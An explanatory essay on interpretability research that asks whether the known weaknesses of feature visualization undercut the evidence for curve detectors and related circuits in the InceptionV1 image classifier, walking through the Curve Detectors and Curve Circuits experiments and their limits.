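# Do the failures of feature visualization undermine the evidence for curve detectors and other vision circuits?

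## What is being claimed about neurons in vision networks, and what is in dispute?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus", to a photograph. For most of the 2010s the best ones were convolutional neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in such a network, called weights, until the labels come out right. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, so people don't know exactly how the trained network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying what the parts inside a network compute.

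In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that many single neurons in image classifiers detect things a person can name, such as curves or dog heads, and that the weights between those neurons form algorithms a person can read. The research that grew out of this is called the circuits program. Part of its evidence was feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that researchers optimise to excite one neuron as strongly as possible. Later experiments showed that people learn less from these images than from ordinary photographs, and that networks process the two differently. The dispute is over how much of what the circuits program claimed about neurons still has support.

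### From pixels to activations

Most of the work on both sides concerns a single network. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) named it GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*, and most later papers call it InceptionV1. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or about 150,000 numbers in total.

The first layer applies filters to them. A filter is a block of weights that covers a small patch of the image, here 7 pixels by 7. The network multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

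a = max(0, w · p + b)

Here p is the patch, w the weights, b the constant, and a the activation. One simple edge detector is a filter with positive weights on its left half and equally strong negative weights on its right half. Its activation is high where a bright area meets a dark one on its right, and almost zero on a blank wall.

The network then slides the same filter across the whole image in steps of two pixels, which produces a 112 by 112 grid of activations called a channel. The first layer has 64 filters and so 64 channels, which the next layer takes as input, much as the first took the three colours. By layer 3b, which contains the best-studied curve detectors, the grid has shrunk to 28 by 28 and the number of channels has grown to 480. The final layer outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each category the network can assign.

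Strictly, a "neuron" is one cell in one of these grids, but writers often use the word for a whole channel, since every cell in a channel applies the same weights at a different place. "Unit" can mean either. The most studied curve detector, 3b:379, is channel 379 of layer 3b.

A first-layer filter is easy to inspect because its weights apply to pixels, so they can be viewed as a small picture. The weights of a unit in layer 3b apply to the activations of earlier units, so they can't be interpreted without knowing what those units do.

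InceptionV1 set a new state of the art in the 2014 ImageNet competition with a twelfth of the parameters of the 2012 winner, by Szegedy and colleagues' count, but people kept studying it for other reasons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, developed their methods on this network and released the code. A companion page, *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, lets anyone browse a picture of every unit from layer 3a to layer 5b. With around 10,000 units, the network is also small enough for a team to examine one unit at a time. The circuits papers took most of their examples from it, and so did many of their critics. This makes the dispute easier to judge, since the two sides are often discussing the same network, but it is a narrow base for claims about neural networks in general.

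### Making an image that excites a unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the basic technique, which they called activation maximization. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. Activation maximization does the reverse: it holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The goal is

x* = arg max h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

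where h(x) is the unit's activation for image x. The condition on the right fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so that the search cannot succeed merely by turning up the contrast. The search begins from random pixels. At each step the computer works out the gradient, that is, how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. It stops when the activation no longer rises by much.

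Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started from nine random images per unit and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern, which the mathematics does not guarantee. The agreement broke down with 20-by-20-pixel patches, which are far smaller than the 224-by-224-pixel images InceptionV1 takes. Erhan and colleagues doubted that a simple picture could still represent a higher-layer unit if the images were much larger.

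On networks of that kind the bare recipe produces static. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, and a person sees coloured noise. The usual remedy is to add a penalty, called a regulariser:

x* = arg max [ a(x) − R(x) ]

The term a(x) is the activation again, and R(x) is large for images that look unnatural by some chosen measure. Each step now follows two gradients:

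x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The numbers ε₁ and ε₂ set how strongly each one influences the result. A feature visualization is therefore a compromise between what activates the unit and what the researcher considers a reasonable picture.

The 2017 recipe gets much of its effect by transforming the image at random. At each of 2,560 steps, the program randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again before following the gradient. This removes fragile noise. The program also builds the image out of waves of different coarseness instead of single pixels, which makes broad shapes easier to form than fine grain. *Feature Visualization* reports that it is hard to tell whether using waves only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

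Each of these choices can distort the result. A penalty on fine detail removes static, but it can also weaken edges, which are fine detail too. Random rotation favours patterns that work over a range of angles, so it can misrepresent a unit that is supposed to respond to one angle, though a rotation of five degrees probably does little harm. Some researchers use a learned prior, a second model trained on photographs that keeps the image realistic. This gives the most photorealistic results, but nobody can be sure which parts came from the unit and which from the second model.

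The choice of what to maximise also affects the picture. An optimiser set to raise the probability of one category will often do so by making the other categories less likely, so the 2017 paper favours maximising the category's raw score. Even then, the picture may not be specific to its unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that strongly excites the output for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the one for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike.

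Optimisation also usually returns only one extreme example, which can mislead. The simple visualization of unit 143 in layer 4a contains eyes and downward curves, so a reader would guess that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the 2017 researchers generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, and "fur texture" became the better description. Photographs supported this description, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But rewarding difference can also make unrelated details appear, such as eyes.

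### Photographs as the alternative

The older way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called dataset exemplars. Because these are real images, we know the network could encounter inputs like them. We can also look at photographs that activate the unit moderately or barely, whereas optimisation produces only images that activate it very strongly.

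The photographs that excite a unit most strongly are ambiguous evidence of what it detects. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that photograph whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. The top nine photographs may also show just one of several things that excite the unit, and the collection may not include the most informative image.

Optimisation is a fairly good way to tell whether a neuron responds to the bird or the branch, because a branch should appear in an image grown from noise only if drawing it raised the neuron's activation. The 2017 paper therefore says that the method separates causes from things that merely correlate with them. Olah and colleagues make the stronger claim that visualization "establishes a causal link", because everything in the image is there to make the neuron fire more.

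That is true in a limited sense. When the formula includes a regulariser, the regulariser produces some of what appears in the image. The image also shows only that a curve drawn in this odd style is enough to excite the unit. It doesn't show whether curves are what excite the unit in photographs, or whether other things excite it just as much. "Feature Visualization" (2017) says, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding," and describes the method as one building block, for use with other tools.

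### The three claims of the circuits program

*Zoom In* describes its claims as "deliberately speculative" and compares them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

The claim about features is that networks consist of meaningful parts that people can study and understand. A feature here is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Often the combination contains just one neuron, so one can say that the neuron itself detects something, such as curves or floppy ears.

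The claim about circuits is that the weights connecting features are meaningful too. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. The circuits that Olah and colleagues studied usually had fewer than a dozen features. If a unit detects circles, for instance, its weights should show how it assembles a circle from curves.

The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. "Zoom In" describes its evidence for this claim as anecdotal. It reports curve detectors and a few other low-level features in several networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but does not compare them systematically.

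Many researchers doubted that meaningful neurons exist beyond the simplest kinds. They suspected that a supposed object detector was really detecting a texture that happened to appear with the object. Curve detectors made a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which far fewer people accept.

"Zoom In" acknowledges that not every neuron responds to a single feature. Unit 55 of layer 4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond strongly to two or more unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make circuits much harder to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections combined into one.

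*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small pilot in which the language model GPT-5.4 rated sets of four generated images for each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, scoring from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. The neurons averaged 2.24. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as combinations of many features of which few are active at once, scored substantially higher. This suggests that a randomly chosen neuron often does not cleanly detect any one concept. However, a low score could also mean that the generated images are a poor guide to what the neuron detects, and the dispute is mostly about which explanation is right.

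### The argument against the neuron claims

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, describe visualization methods as "the foundation of our knowledge" about the inner workings of networks. If that is right, trouble with the method is trouble for nearly everything built on it. The argument runs like this:

1. Feature visualizations are an unreliable guide to what a unit does with ordinary images.
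2. Claims that particular neurons detect particular things used feature visualizations as evidence.
3. Therefore those claims have no support.

Geirhos and colleagues do not go as far as line 3. They recommend visualizations as a useful tool for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and they advise researchers always to combine them with other methods. Olah and colleagues gave much the same advice.

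The argument is invalid as stated, because a claim supported by several kinds of evidence does not lose all its support when one kind fails. Line 2 would have to state either that visualizations were the only evidence or that the rest of the evidence depended on them. Such dependence is easy to miss. For example, a researcher might decide from a visualization that a unit detects curves, then interpret the next layer's weights on the assumption that they take curves as input. The weights look like separate evidence, but their interpretation depends on the visualization. Even if line 3 were true, it would not make the claims false, since a unit can detect curves whether or not anyone has good evidence that it does.

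Geirhos and colleagues call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant data. Their formal definition instead describes two units that share a visualization but behave differently. A changed visualization might be harmless if it still showed a curve, but two units with the same visualization and different behaviour are a direct obstacle to inferring what a unit does from its visualization. In either case, showing that the method can fail does not establish how often it has failed, or whether it failed for unit 3b:379.

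Much also depends on the argument's target. If the target is the method, the argument needs only line 1, and its conclusion is that nobody should rely on a visualization without outside checks. "Feature Visualization" (2017) had already conceded much of this.

If the argument is aimed at a claim about one unit, such as the claim that 3b:379 detects curves of a certain orientation, it has to address all the evidence about that unit. Such a claim can also combine two claims, one about the information the unit carries and one about the information the rest of the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A unit might respond only to curves while the network makes little use of it, and no picture of the unit would reveal this.

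The argument needs much more evidence to count against the program as a whole. It would have to show that visualizations misled researchers about many units, or that the program's labels were generally based on pictures and little else. One could also argue that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. Hu and colleagues think researchers should treat the neuron as a hypothesis about where the explanation lies, and they list feature visualization among methods whose compelling images may have only a weak tie to the computation. They do not conclude that neurons are the wrong level, because other researchers have found interpretable units whose manipulation changes what a network does. Even if single neurons are the wrong level, the features claim could still hold to some extent, since it has allowed for combinations of neurons from the start.

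The evidence was also stronger for some features than for others. For a unit that they believe detects dog heads in any pose, Olah and colleagues regard a visualization together with dataset exemplars as "already quite a strong argument". A critic of visualization can fairly object that most of the support then comes from the exemplars. For curve detectors, they list seven arguments, only one of which is visualization.

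## What evidence did the curve-detector study offer?

Most of the evidence about how these units behave comes from one article, *Curve Detectors*, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published in 2020 as a follow-up to "Zoom In". They studied ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 and argue that each unit responds to many kinds of curve but has a preferred orientation, and that its activation falls gradually as a curve turns away from that orientation. Brightness, texture and colour make little difference. Together, the ten units cover every orientation.

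Curves were a practical choice because a short program can draw thousands of them with known properties, which would be much harder for floppy ears. The units are also only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can follow the connections back to the input. Even so, the team expected the job to take a week, and it took months. Some of the work with photographs had to be done by hand, so the team did that part only for 3b:379, which is why that unit is the best documented of the ten.

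The curve-detector study was written partly for sceptics. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk from the same year, Olah listed several papers that questioned whether neurons track meaningful things, including one from 2018 by Geirhos, who later led the 2023 critique of feature visualization. The disagreement did not surprise Olah, since machine learning has no tradition of evaluating claims like "this neuron detects dog heads". The curve study borrows from neuroscience, which has such a tradition. Neuroscientists have long shown animals simple drawn shapes, varied one property at a time, and recorded how a single cell responds.

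### The four claims

"Unit 3b:379 detects curves" can mean several things. At its weakest, it means that when the unit fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve. Cammarata and colleagues think this is easy to show, and they defend four claims they expect to be more contentious.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence they assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The units respond to curves, and not to something else that tends to appear alongside curves | Feature visualizations and visualizations of attribution |
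| Generality | The units respond to curves of many radii, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture | Synthetic stimuli |
| Purity | The units have no meaningful second function | Photographs sorted by activation and labelled by hand, visualizations of attribution, and (in the sequel) the weights |
| Family | The units together span all orientations | None named next to the claim, but the rotation experiment tests it |

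The claim of causality is the most exposed to criticism of feature visualization. "Curve Detectors" supports it with two kinds of optimised image, on the grounds that "running it in reverse" produces a curve. Olah used the method in the same way in his talk. The photographs that excite unit 4b:409 show dogs' heads, but a unit that detected snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads, might respond to the same photographs. The visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which Olah took as confirmation that the unit detects something more like a whole head.

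The units also respond weakly to straight edges and angles. Cammarata and colleagues don't count these responses against the purity claim, because they regard them as a natural by-product of the way the network detects curves. That may well be right, but it's a claim about how the network computes the response, so measurements of the response alone can't settle it.

### Optimised images

Every time the team optimised an image for one of these units, they got curves. The two sides of the curve tend to have bright, opposite colours, which Cammarata and colleagues interpret as a preference for a change of colour at the boundary. Small lines also regularly stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, so they call this effect combing.

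Because one optimised image can mislead, the team also generated sets of images with a diversity term, the kind of reward for differing that the 2017 researchers used on the fur unit in layer 4a. *Feature Visualization* gives one formula for such a term. For each image, the program takes every pair of channels i and j in a layer, multiplies their activations at each position, and adds up the products:

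G(i, j) = Σ a_i(x, y) · a_j(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

The table G records which channels are active together, but not where in the image this happens. The program then compares the tables of every pair of images, m and n:

D = − Σ (G_m · G_n) / (‖G_m‖ ‖G_n‖), summed over all pairs with m ≠ n

Each fraction is 1 when two tables have the same pattern and 0 when they have nothing in common. Because of the minus sign, the optimiser raises D by making the images less alike, while also seeking a high activation for the unit.

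A unit can fail this test. When the 2017 researchers applied it to unit 4e:55, they got images of cats, foxes and cars. The curve units kept producing curves, which Cammarata and colleagues call strong evidence that these units aren't polysemantic in the usual sense of responding about equally to different kinds of thing.

The words "about equally" matter because an optimiser looks for whatever excites the unit most, so it would probably miss something that excites the unit a third as much. Cammarata and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a unit might behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation, or respond weakly to some other class of image that never appears in the visualizations.

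The team sees combing, in which lines appear at right angles to the curve, in visualizations of curve detectors from many models, including some trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects. The visualizations don't show why it occurs. Important curves in the modern world may often have lines at right angles to them, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Combing could also help the network detect fur, give the curve more contrast with its surroundings, or be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. The team doesn't favour any of these explanations. They also cite an experiment in which one of the images that most excited a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex was a circular shape with lines protruding from it. But that image came from a process similar to feature visualization, so it does little to rule out the possibility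 that the method exaggerates combing.

### Photographs at every level of activation

Cammarata and colleagues write that there is no substitute for looking at a unit's responses to real images to find out what it does in practice. They first counted how often 3b:379 fires and found that it does so in just 11 percent of cases. Its average total is about −200 before the network replaces negative totals with zero. When the unit does fire, it usually fires weakly. Its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, meaning that each equal step up in activation reduces the number of cases by the same factor.

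They then drew random samples from every part of this range, including the negative part, and arranged them in order. The highest activations come from curves that resemble the unit's feature visualization. Weak positive activations come from imperfect curves, which are too flat, turned slightly the wrong way or flawed in some other way. Totals around zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, plus some curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative totals come from curves more than 45 degrees away from it.

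In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) also sampled photographs from ten evenly spaced bands of activation to avoid being misled by the top examples.

Many of the images that activate unit 3b:379 most strongly are pictures of clocks, and we still can't tell from the activation alone whether the unit responded to the curved rim or to something else about clocks.

The team's answer was attribution, which means dividing the credit for a response among the things that contributed to it. The total for a unit in layer 3b is, to a good approximation, the same kind of weighted sum as in the first layer, with activations from layer 3a in place of pixels:

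z = b + Σ w_i · a_i

A 3a unit's contribution to the total is its activation at one position multiplied by its weight (w_i · a_i). The list of contributions is long and hard to read, so the team turned it into a picture by optimising an image to excite the 3a units in proportion to their contributions. They concluded from these pictures that the curves in the photographs made the curve detector fire, rather than something that merely appeared alongside them.

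One small difficulty is that this division of credit is not exact. Olah and colleagues note that the curve detectors belong to a part of the network with an extra step between the two layers, and that treating the connection as one set of weights ignores a point where negative values become zero.

A more serious difficulty is that the team used the absolute values of the contributions, so that the picture would show both what made the unit fire and what held it back. A curve in the picture therefore influenced the unit, but the influence may have been inhibitory. The underlying numbers include the signs, so anyone could use them to separate the two kinds of influence.

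Finally, the picture is itself a feature visualization, this time of a combination of 3a units. The arithmetic would be valid even if every visualization were worthless, but it yields only a list of numbered units and their contributions. Concluding "it was the curve" from that list requires knowing what those units detect. The attribution pictures are therefore a less independent check on the feature visualizations than they first appear to be.

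### Labelling 800 photographs by hand

Cammarata also did something much less sophisticated. He labelled more than 800 images himself, without seeing how strongly each had activated 3b:379. The team divided the unit's activations into bins 100 wide and sampled the same number of images from each, so that the rare strong responses would be well represented. There were four labels:

- curve, for a curve that crosses most of the image and has an orientation similar to the unit's feature visualization;
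- imperfect curve, for a similar curve with a significant defect, such as being too flat or slightly off in orientation;
- opposing curve, for a curve more than 45 degrees away from the one in the visualization;
- unrelated, for an image with no curve.

When the team compared the labels with the activations, the labels separated cleanly. Images with strong activations were overwhelmingly curves.

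Even here, the labels rely on the visualization to define the right orientation. That probably does no harm. The labeller could have used an angle in degrees instead, and if the visualization had been wrong, the labels should not have matched the activations. They did match, which is some evidence that the visualization of this unit is accurate.

A bigger limitation is that the only labeller was an author who knew the hypothesis. Hiding the activations stopped him from adjusting his labels to fit them, but with one labeller the study couldn't measure how often another person would have chosen the same labels.

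Many of the images that activated the unit had not been labelled as curves of either kind. Cammarata and colleagues checked the attribution pictures for these images and found subtle curves in many of them. After staring at one kind of pattern for too long, Cammarata had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team concluded that in these cases the unit was a "superhuman curve detector".

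The unit may have been responding to subtle curves in the disputed images. But the team explains these apparent errors using a visualization built from units it already believes detect curves. A second person could have labelled the disputed images, mixed with images that did not activate the unit, without knowing which were which. If that person had found subtle curves much more often in the disputed images, the team's explanation would have been much stronger.

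Strong activations are so rare that they don't show up on an ordinary plot of how often each activation level occurs. The unit almost always responds weakly or not at all, and the labels are messiest for the weak responses. Worse, most of the images labelled as curves also fall in the silent or weak range when each bin is weighted by how common it is.

This is why the study has no precision-recall curve, the usual way to grade a detector. Precision is the share of the detector's hits that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. Suppose the unit fires on 11 percent of a million patches and is silent on the other 890,000, and that it fires strongly on 1,000 patches, all of them curves. (Only the 11 percent is a real figure.) If a labeller wrongly marks 1 percent of the silent patches as curves, the unit will seem to have missed 8,900 curves, and its recall will appear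 to be about 10 percent.

That is a good reason not to trust such a number. It also means the labels can't show that the unit detects most curves, because a unit that missed nine curves in ten would produce the same figures.

Cammarata and colleagues instead asked how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's expected activation, that is, its average output:

E[a] = Σ a · p(a)

where p(a) is how often the activation a occurs. A strong response counts for more than a weak one, in proportion to its size. For example, imagine a unit that outputs 10 at nine positions in a hundred, 400 at one position, and zero at the rest. The strong response is only a tenth of the times the unit fires, but it supplies 400 of the total output of 490, or about 82 percent. The later layers receive this output, so the measure is a rough guide to how much each kind of image can influence the rest of the network.

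By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of what 3b:379 does. The team calls the measure conservative because high values may disproportionately influence later layers. In some places, for instance, the network keeps only the largest activation in a neighbourhood.

Still, 55 percent is not a large majority. The other 45 percent comes from images that the labeller considered unrelated or opposed to the preferred curve. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire, and conclude that any second function would have to be rare. The samples taken at different levels support this conclusion, because no other recognisable category recurs in them as cars do for 4e:55. But the figure alone is also compatible with a unit that detects curves well when it fires strongly and responds much less selectively the rest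 of the time.

### Rotating photographs

The next experiment tests whether the ten units really detect the same thing at different angles. The team took photographs that excite a curve unit, rotated them little by little, and recorded the activations of the whole family at each step. Plotting these activations against the angle gives a set of tuning curves. (A curve, unlike a straight line, has to turn through a full 360 degrees before it looks the same again, because half a turn leaves it bulging the other way.)

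Each unit's activation forms a roughly bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation. As one unit stops firing, the next one starts. Ten units covering 360 degrees would have preferred orientations 36 degrees apart on average.

Part of this result was almost inevitable, because a photograph chosen for strongly exciting a unit will probably excite it less once the photograph is changed, whatever the unit detects. But the selection doesn't explain why a neighbouring unit takes over, or why the units take over in order all the way round. Units that responded to clocks, wheels and bowls for unrelated reasons would be very unlikely to behave this way. The experiment also uses no optimised images, so it is some of the better evidence in the study for anyone who distrusts such images.

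Like other experiments on photographs, the rotation experiment does not isolate the curve. Rotating a picture of a clock turns its markings and shading along with its rim, so the result shows only that the units respond to the orientation of something in the picture.

### Curves drawn by a program

To isolate the curve, the team wrote a program that drew curves with different orientations and radii. They recorded the activation of a unit such as 3b:379 for each combination and plotted the results as a heatmap, with orientation along one side, radius along the other, and the colour of each cell showing the activation.

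Simple drawings turned out to be remarkably effective. The best ones produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on the dataset, and these drawings had about the same orientation and curvature as the unit's feature visualization. (A standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution a value 24 of them out would essentially never occur. Strong activations of 3b:379 are much more common than a bell shape would allow, so the figure shows that the response is very strong by the unit's own standards, but it shouldn't be turned into odds.)

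These drawings address the problem with clocks because they contain no clocks, wheels, fur or background scenery. Nobody used the network to make them, so an optimiser had no chance to exploit quirks of the unit. However, a drawn curve is as unlike a photograph as a feature visualization is, and good behaviour on drawings wouldn't guarantee good behaviour on photographs, so it helps that the study also includes photographs.

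The bright region in the heatmap is roughly triangular because the unit responds to a wide range of orientations when the curve is tight and a narrow range when it is nearly straight. Cammarata and colleagues explain this geometrically. A tight curve turns through many directions within a small space, and a full circle contains every orientation of curve, so some part of it always matches the unit's preferred orientation, whereas a straight line contains no curve at all. The team also found that changing the colours and filling in the shapes made little difference to the unit's response, as the photographs had suggested. This fits with the colour preference in the visualizations if the unit responds to a difference between the two sides of the curve and the particular colours don't matter much.

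The units respond to curves of such varied radii that they respond somewhat even to straight edges, which are in effect curves of infinite radius. This raised the possibility that they respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. The team couldn't test every shape, so they chose angles as a test case because angles have two straight arms and no arc.

The unit responded to angles when either arm lay along the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly to the angle that most resembled that curve. The team then drew a series of shapes that changed from a sharp angle into a smooth arc, and each step towards roundness raised the strongest activation. Rounding the corner should have made much less difference if the unit were only detecting edges in the right places, so the result favours the hypothesis that it detects curves.

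The heatmaps also show that the triangle isn't smooth. It has thin streaks, which the team calls wisps, where a tiny change in orientation or radius changes the activation dramatically. Some changes too small for a person to notice shift it by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues say that the curve detectors are fragile, and they find the same problem in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer.

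The researchers also expect that many more small changes would switch a unit on or off, because the drawings vary in only two ways, whereas an image can vary in as many ways as it has pixel values. This doesn't refute the generality claim, which concerns broad properties such as radius and colour. But "responds to curves of this orientation" describes the unit's average behaviour, and an individual curve can be an exception for no reason a person could see.

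### Gaps between the orientations

The team introduced a more compact plot, the radial tuning curve, to compare a whole family of units. It shows each orientation as a direction from the centre and the unit's activation as the distance. A unit with one preferred orientation looks like a single petal.

The petals of the ten units leave two large gaps at the top of the flower and some smaller ones at the bottom, so the units don't cover all orientations equally. This is partly because layer 3b also contains what the team calls double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two orientations and help fill the gaps. The claim that the family covers all orientations is therefore only approximately true of the ten units alone, and the double curve detectors are less pure than the ten.

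Gorton later repeated the measurements with drawn curves and found features, spread across combinations of units, that fill several of the gaps in orientation. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, argues that the curve detectors all read from a single continuous structure in the network's activations. On that view, the network does represent the missing orientations, and it was a mistake to expect a separate unit for each.

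Other researchers have adopted the radial plot. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses it for features in vision transformers, a newer type of network. At each angle, it plots only the highest activation that any drawn curve produces, which makes the plot cleaner but would also hide any wisps.

The team used the same plots to compare the ten units with curve detectors in neighbouring layers. The detectors two layers earlier respond to curves in one range of orientations and also weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The team calls this weak response an echo. Some of it remains in layer 3a, but none in layer 3b.

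In the next layer, 4a, the drawings alone could have misled Cammarata and colleagues. Unit 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves, with some confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and the researchers think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They add that whether to call such a unit a curve detector is partly a matter of judgement. The drawings and photographs agree for 3b:379, but 4a:406 shows that they don't always agree.

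### The seven arguments in "Zoom In"

Before the detailed study appeared, Olah and colleagues had already outlined the case for curve detectors as a list of seven arguments:

1. Feature visualization: optimising an image to excite the units reliably produces curves.
2. Dataset examples: the photographs that excite the units strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite them moderately contain less perfect ones.
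3. Synthetic examples: the units respond as expected to drawn curves of different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning: as a photograph rotates, one unit gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
5. Feature implementation: the weights leading into the units.
6. Feature use: the weights leading out of them.
7. Handwritten circuits: a replacement for the units with all its weights set by hand.

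*Curve Detectors* gives the details for the first four items on the list. The other three concern weights, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined the wiring and the handmade replacement in *Curve Circuits*. Attribution and the hand labelling are not listed separately, though the purity claim depends heavily on them.

The list doesn't show how strong each argument is or how far one relies on another. Olah and colleagues describe the first argument as establishing a causal link, as does *Curve Detectors*. But the drawn curves arguably establish one too, since the experimenter decides what goes into them and can change one property at a time. When Olah asked in his talk how the team could know that they weren't fooling themselves, he answered that they could edit circuits to change what the network does and could rebuild the curve detectors by hand, rather than pointing to a picture.

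Olah and colleagues conclude from the seven arguments that curves make these units fire and that each unit responds to a different orientation. They say only that anything else that might excite the units must be rare or cause weaker activations. They consider this enough to meet the standards of evidence in neuroscience, as they understand them.

Because of the "or" in that last claim, something that excites 3b:379 only weakly could be quite common without contradicting it. Weak activations make up most of the times the unit fires, and on the hand-labelled figures, a good deal of its output comes from images in which the labeller found no suitable curve.

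## What do the network's weights add?

Photographs and drawings show how unit 3b:379 responds, but not how the network computes the response. According to the purity claim, the unit's weak responses to edges and angles are by-products of that computation. Checking this requires looking at the weights.

Researchers can read every weight in InceptionV1 exactly. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) point out that neuroscientists who map a brain's wiring learn only which neurons connect, not how strongly or whether one excites or inhibits the other. Despite having this extra information, few people had studied the weights beyond the first layer. As far as Voss and colleagues know, the circuits project was the first to interpret the weights between a network's inner layers as meaningful algorithms.

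### Reading weights as a recipe

A curve detector in layer 3b takes its input from a window of five by five positions in layer 3a. Each channel in 3a connects to the detector through a grid of 25 weights, which are positive where the channel's activity raises the detector's summed input and negative where it lowers it.

Olah and colleagues examined the grid of weights that connects an early, cruder curve detector in 3a to the 3b curve detector with the same orientation. The strong positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. The total therefore rises when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. For early detectors with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. Line detectors similarly excite the unit when their lines run along the arc.

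Here is an invented example of such a recipe, much simpler than the real unit. Three positions in a row each have three line units, which output 1 for a rising, flat or falling line respectively, and 0 otherwise. To detect an arc opening downwards, like the outline of a hill, another unit gets a weight of +1 from the rising-line unit on the left, the flat-line unit in the middle and the falling-line unit on the right. It gets a weight of −1 from the falling-line unit on the left and the rising-line unit on the right. All other weights are zero, and the constant is −1.

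| Image | Left | Middle | Right | Total with the constant | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-shaped arc | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Sharp peak with no flat part | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Flat straight line | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Valley-shaped arc | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

The peak gets half the arc's response because two of its three pieces match the arc's. The toy unit has no separate mechanism for detecting peaks. If the constant were −0.5 instead of −1, the straight line would get a small response too. A recipe of this kind makes it plausible that the real units' responses to angles and straight edges are also by-products of detecting curves.

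The negative weights may also explain why the echoes, the weak responses to opposite-facing curves, disappear between 3a and 3b. Suppose an opposite-facing curve activates the 3a unit with the preferred orientation at 0.3 and the 3a unit with the opposite orientation at 1. With weights of +1 and −1, the 3b unit's input is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the network replaces with zero.

### Building curve detectors by hand

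*Curve Circuits* traces the computation through the five layers from the pixels to 3b. The first layer contains small edge filters. The second combines them into edge detectors that depend less on the edge's exact position. The third contains detectors of short lines and tiny curves. From these the network builds the line and early curve detectors of 3a, and then the curve detectors of 3b.

Some of the intermediate units are less obvious. *Curve Detectors* describes third-layer units that respond to several nested curves with the same orientation, and suggests that they help the later detectors respond to curves of many radii. It also describes "combed edge" units, which respond to a line with smaller lines sticking out of it. The network uses these units to build the later curve detectors, so they contribute to the combing in the visualizations.

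The whole circuit has around 50,000 parameters. To test the team's understanding of it, Olah built a replacement, which Cammarata then extended. Olah set the curve detectors' weights without consulting the ones that training had produced, much as programmers doing a clean-room reimplementation work from an understanding of what a program does, without copying its code. In his talk, Olah said that the replacement covers hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small Python program fills in the weights.

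*Curve Circuits* compares the handmade units with the natural ones by showing both the same drawn curves. The handmade units' activations approximate those of the natural units across a range of radii and orientations, but the handmade units are less robust to changes in colour and texture.

This is good evidence that the recipe works. If Olah had misunderstood how edges combine into lines or lines into curves, the handmade units would probably not have responded to curves of the right orientation. The comparison also doesn't use feature visualization, since a person set the weights and a program drew the test images.

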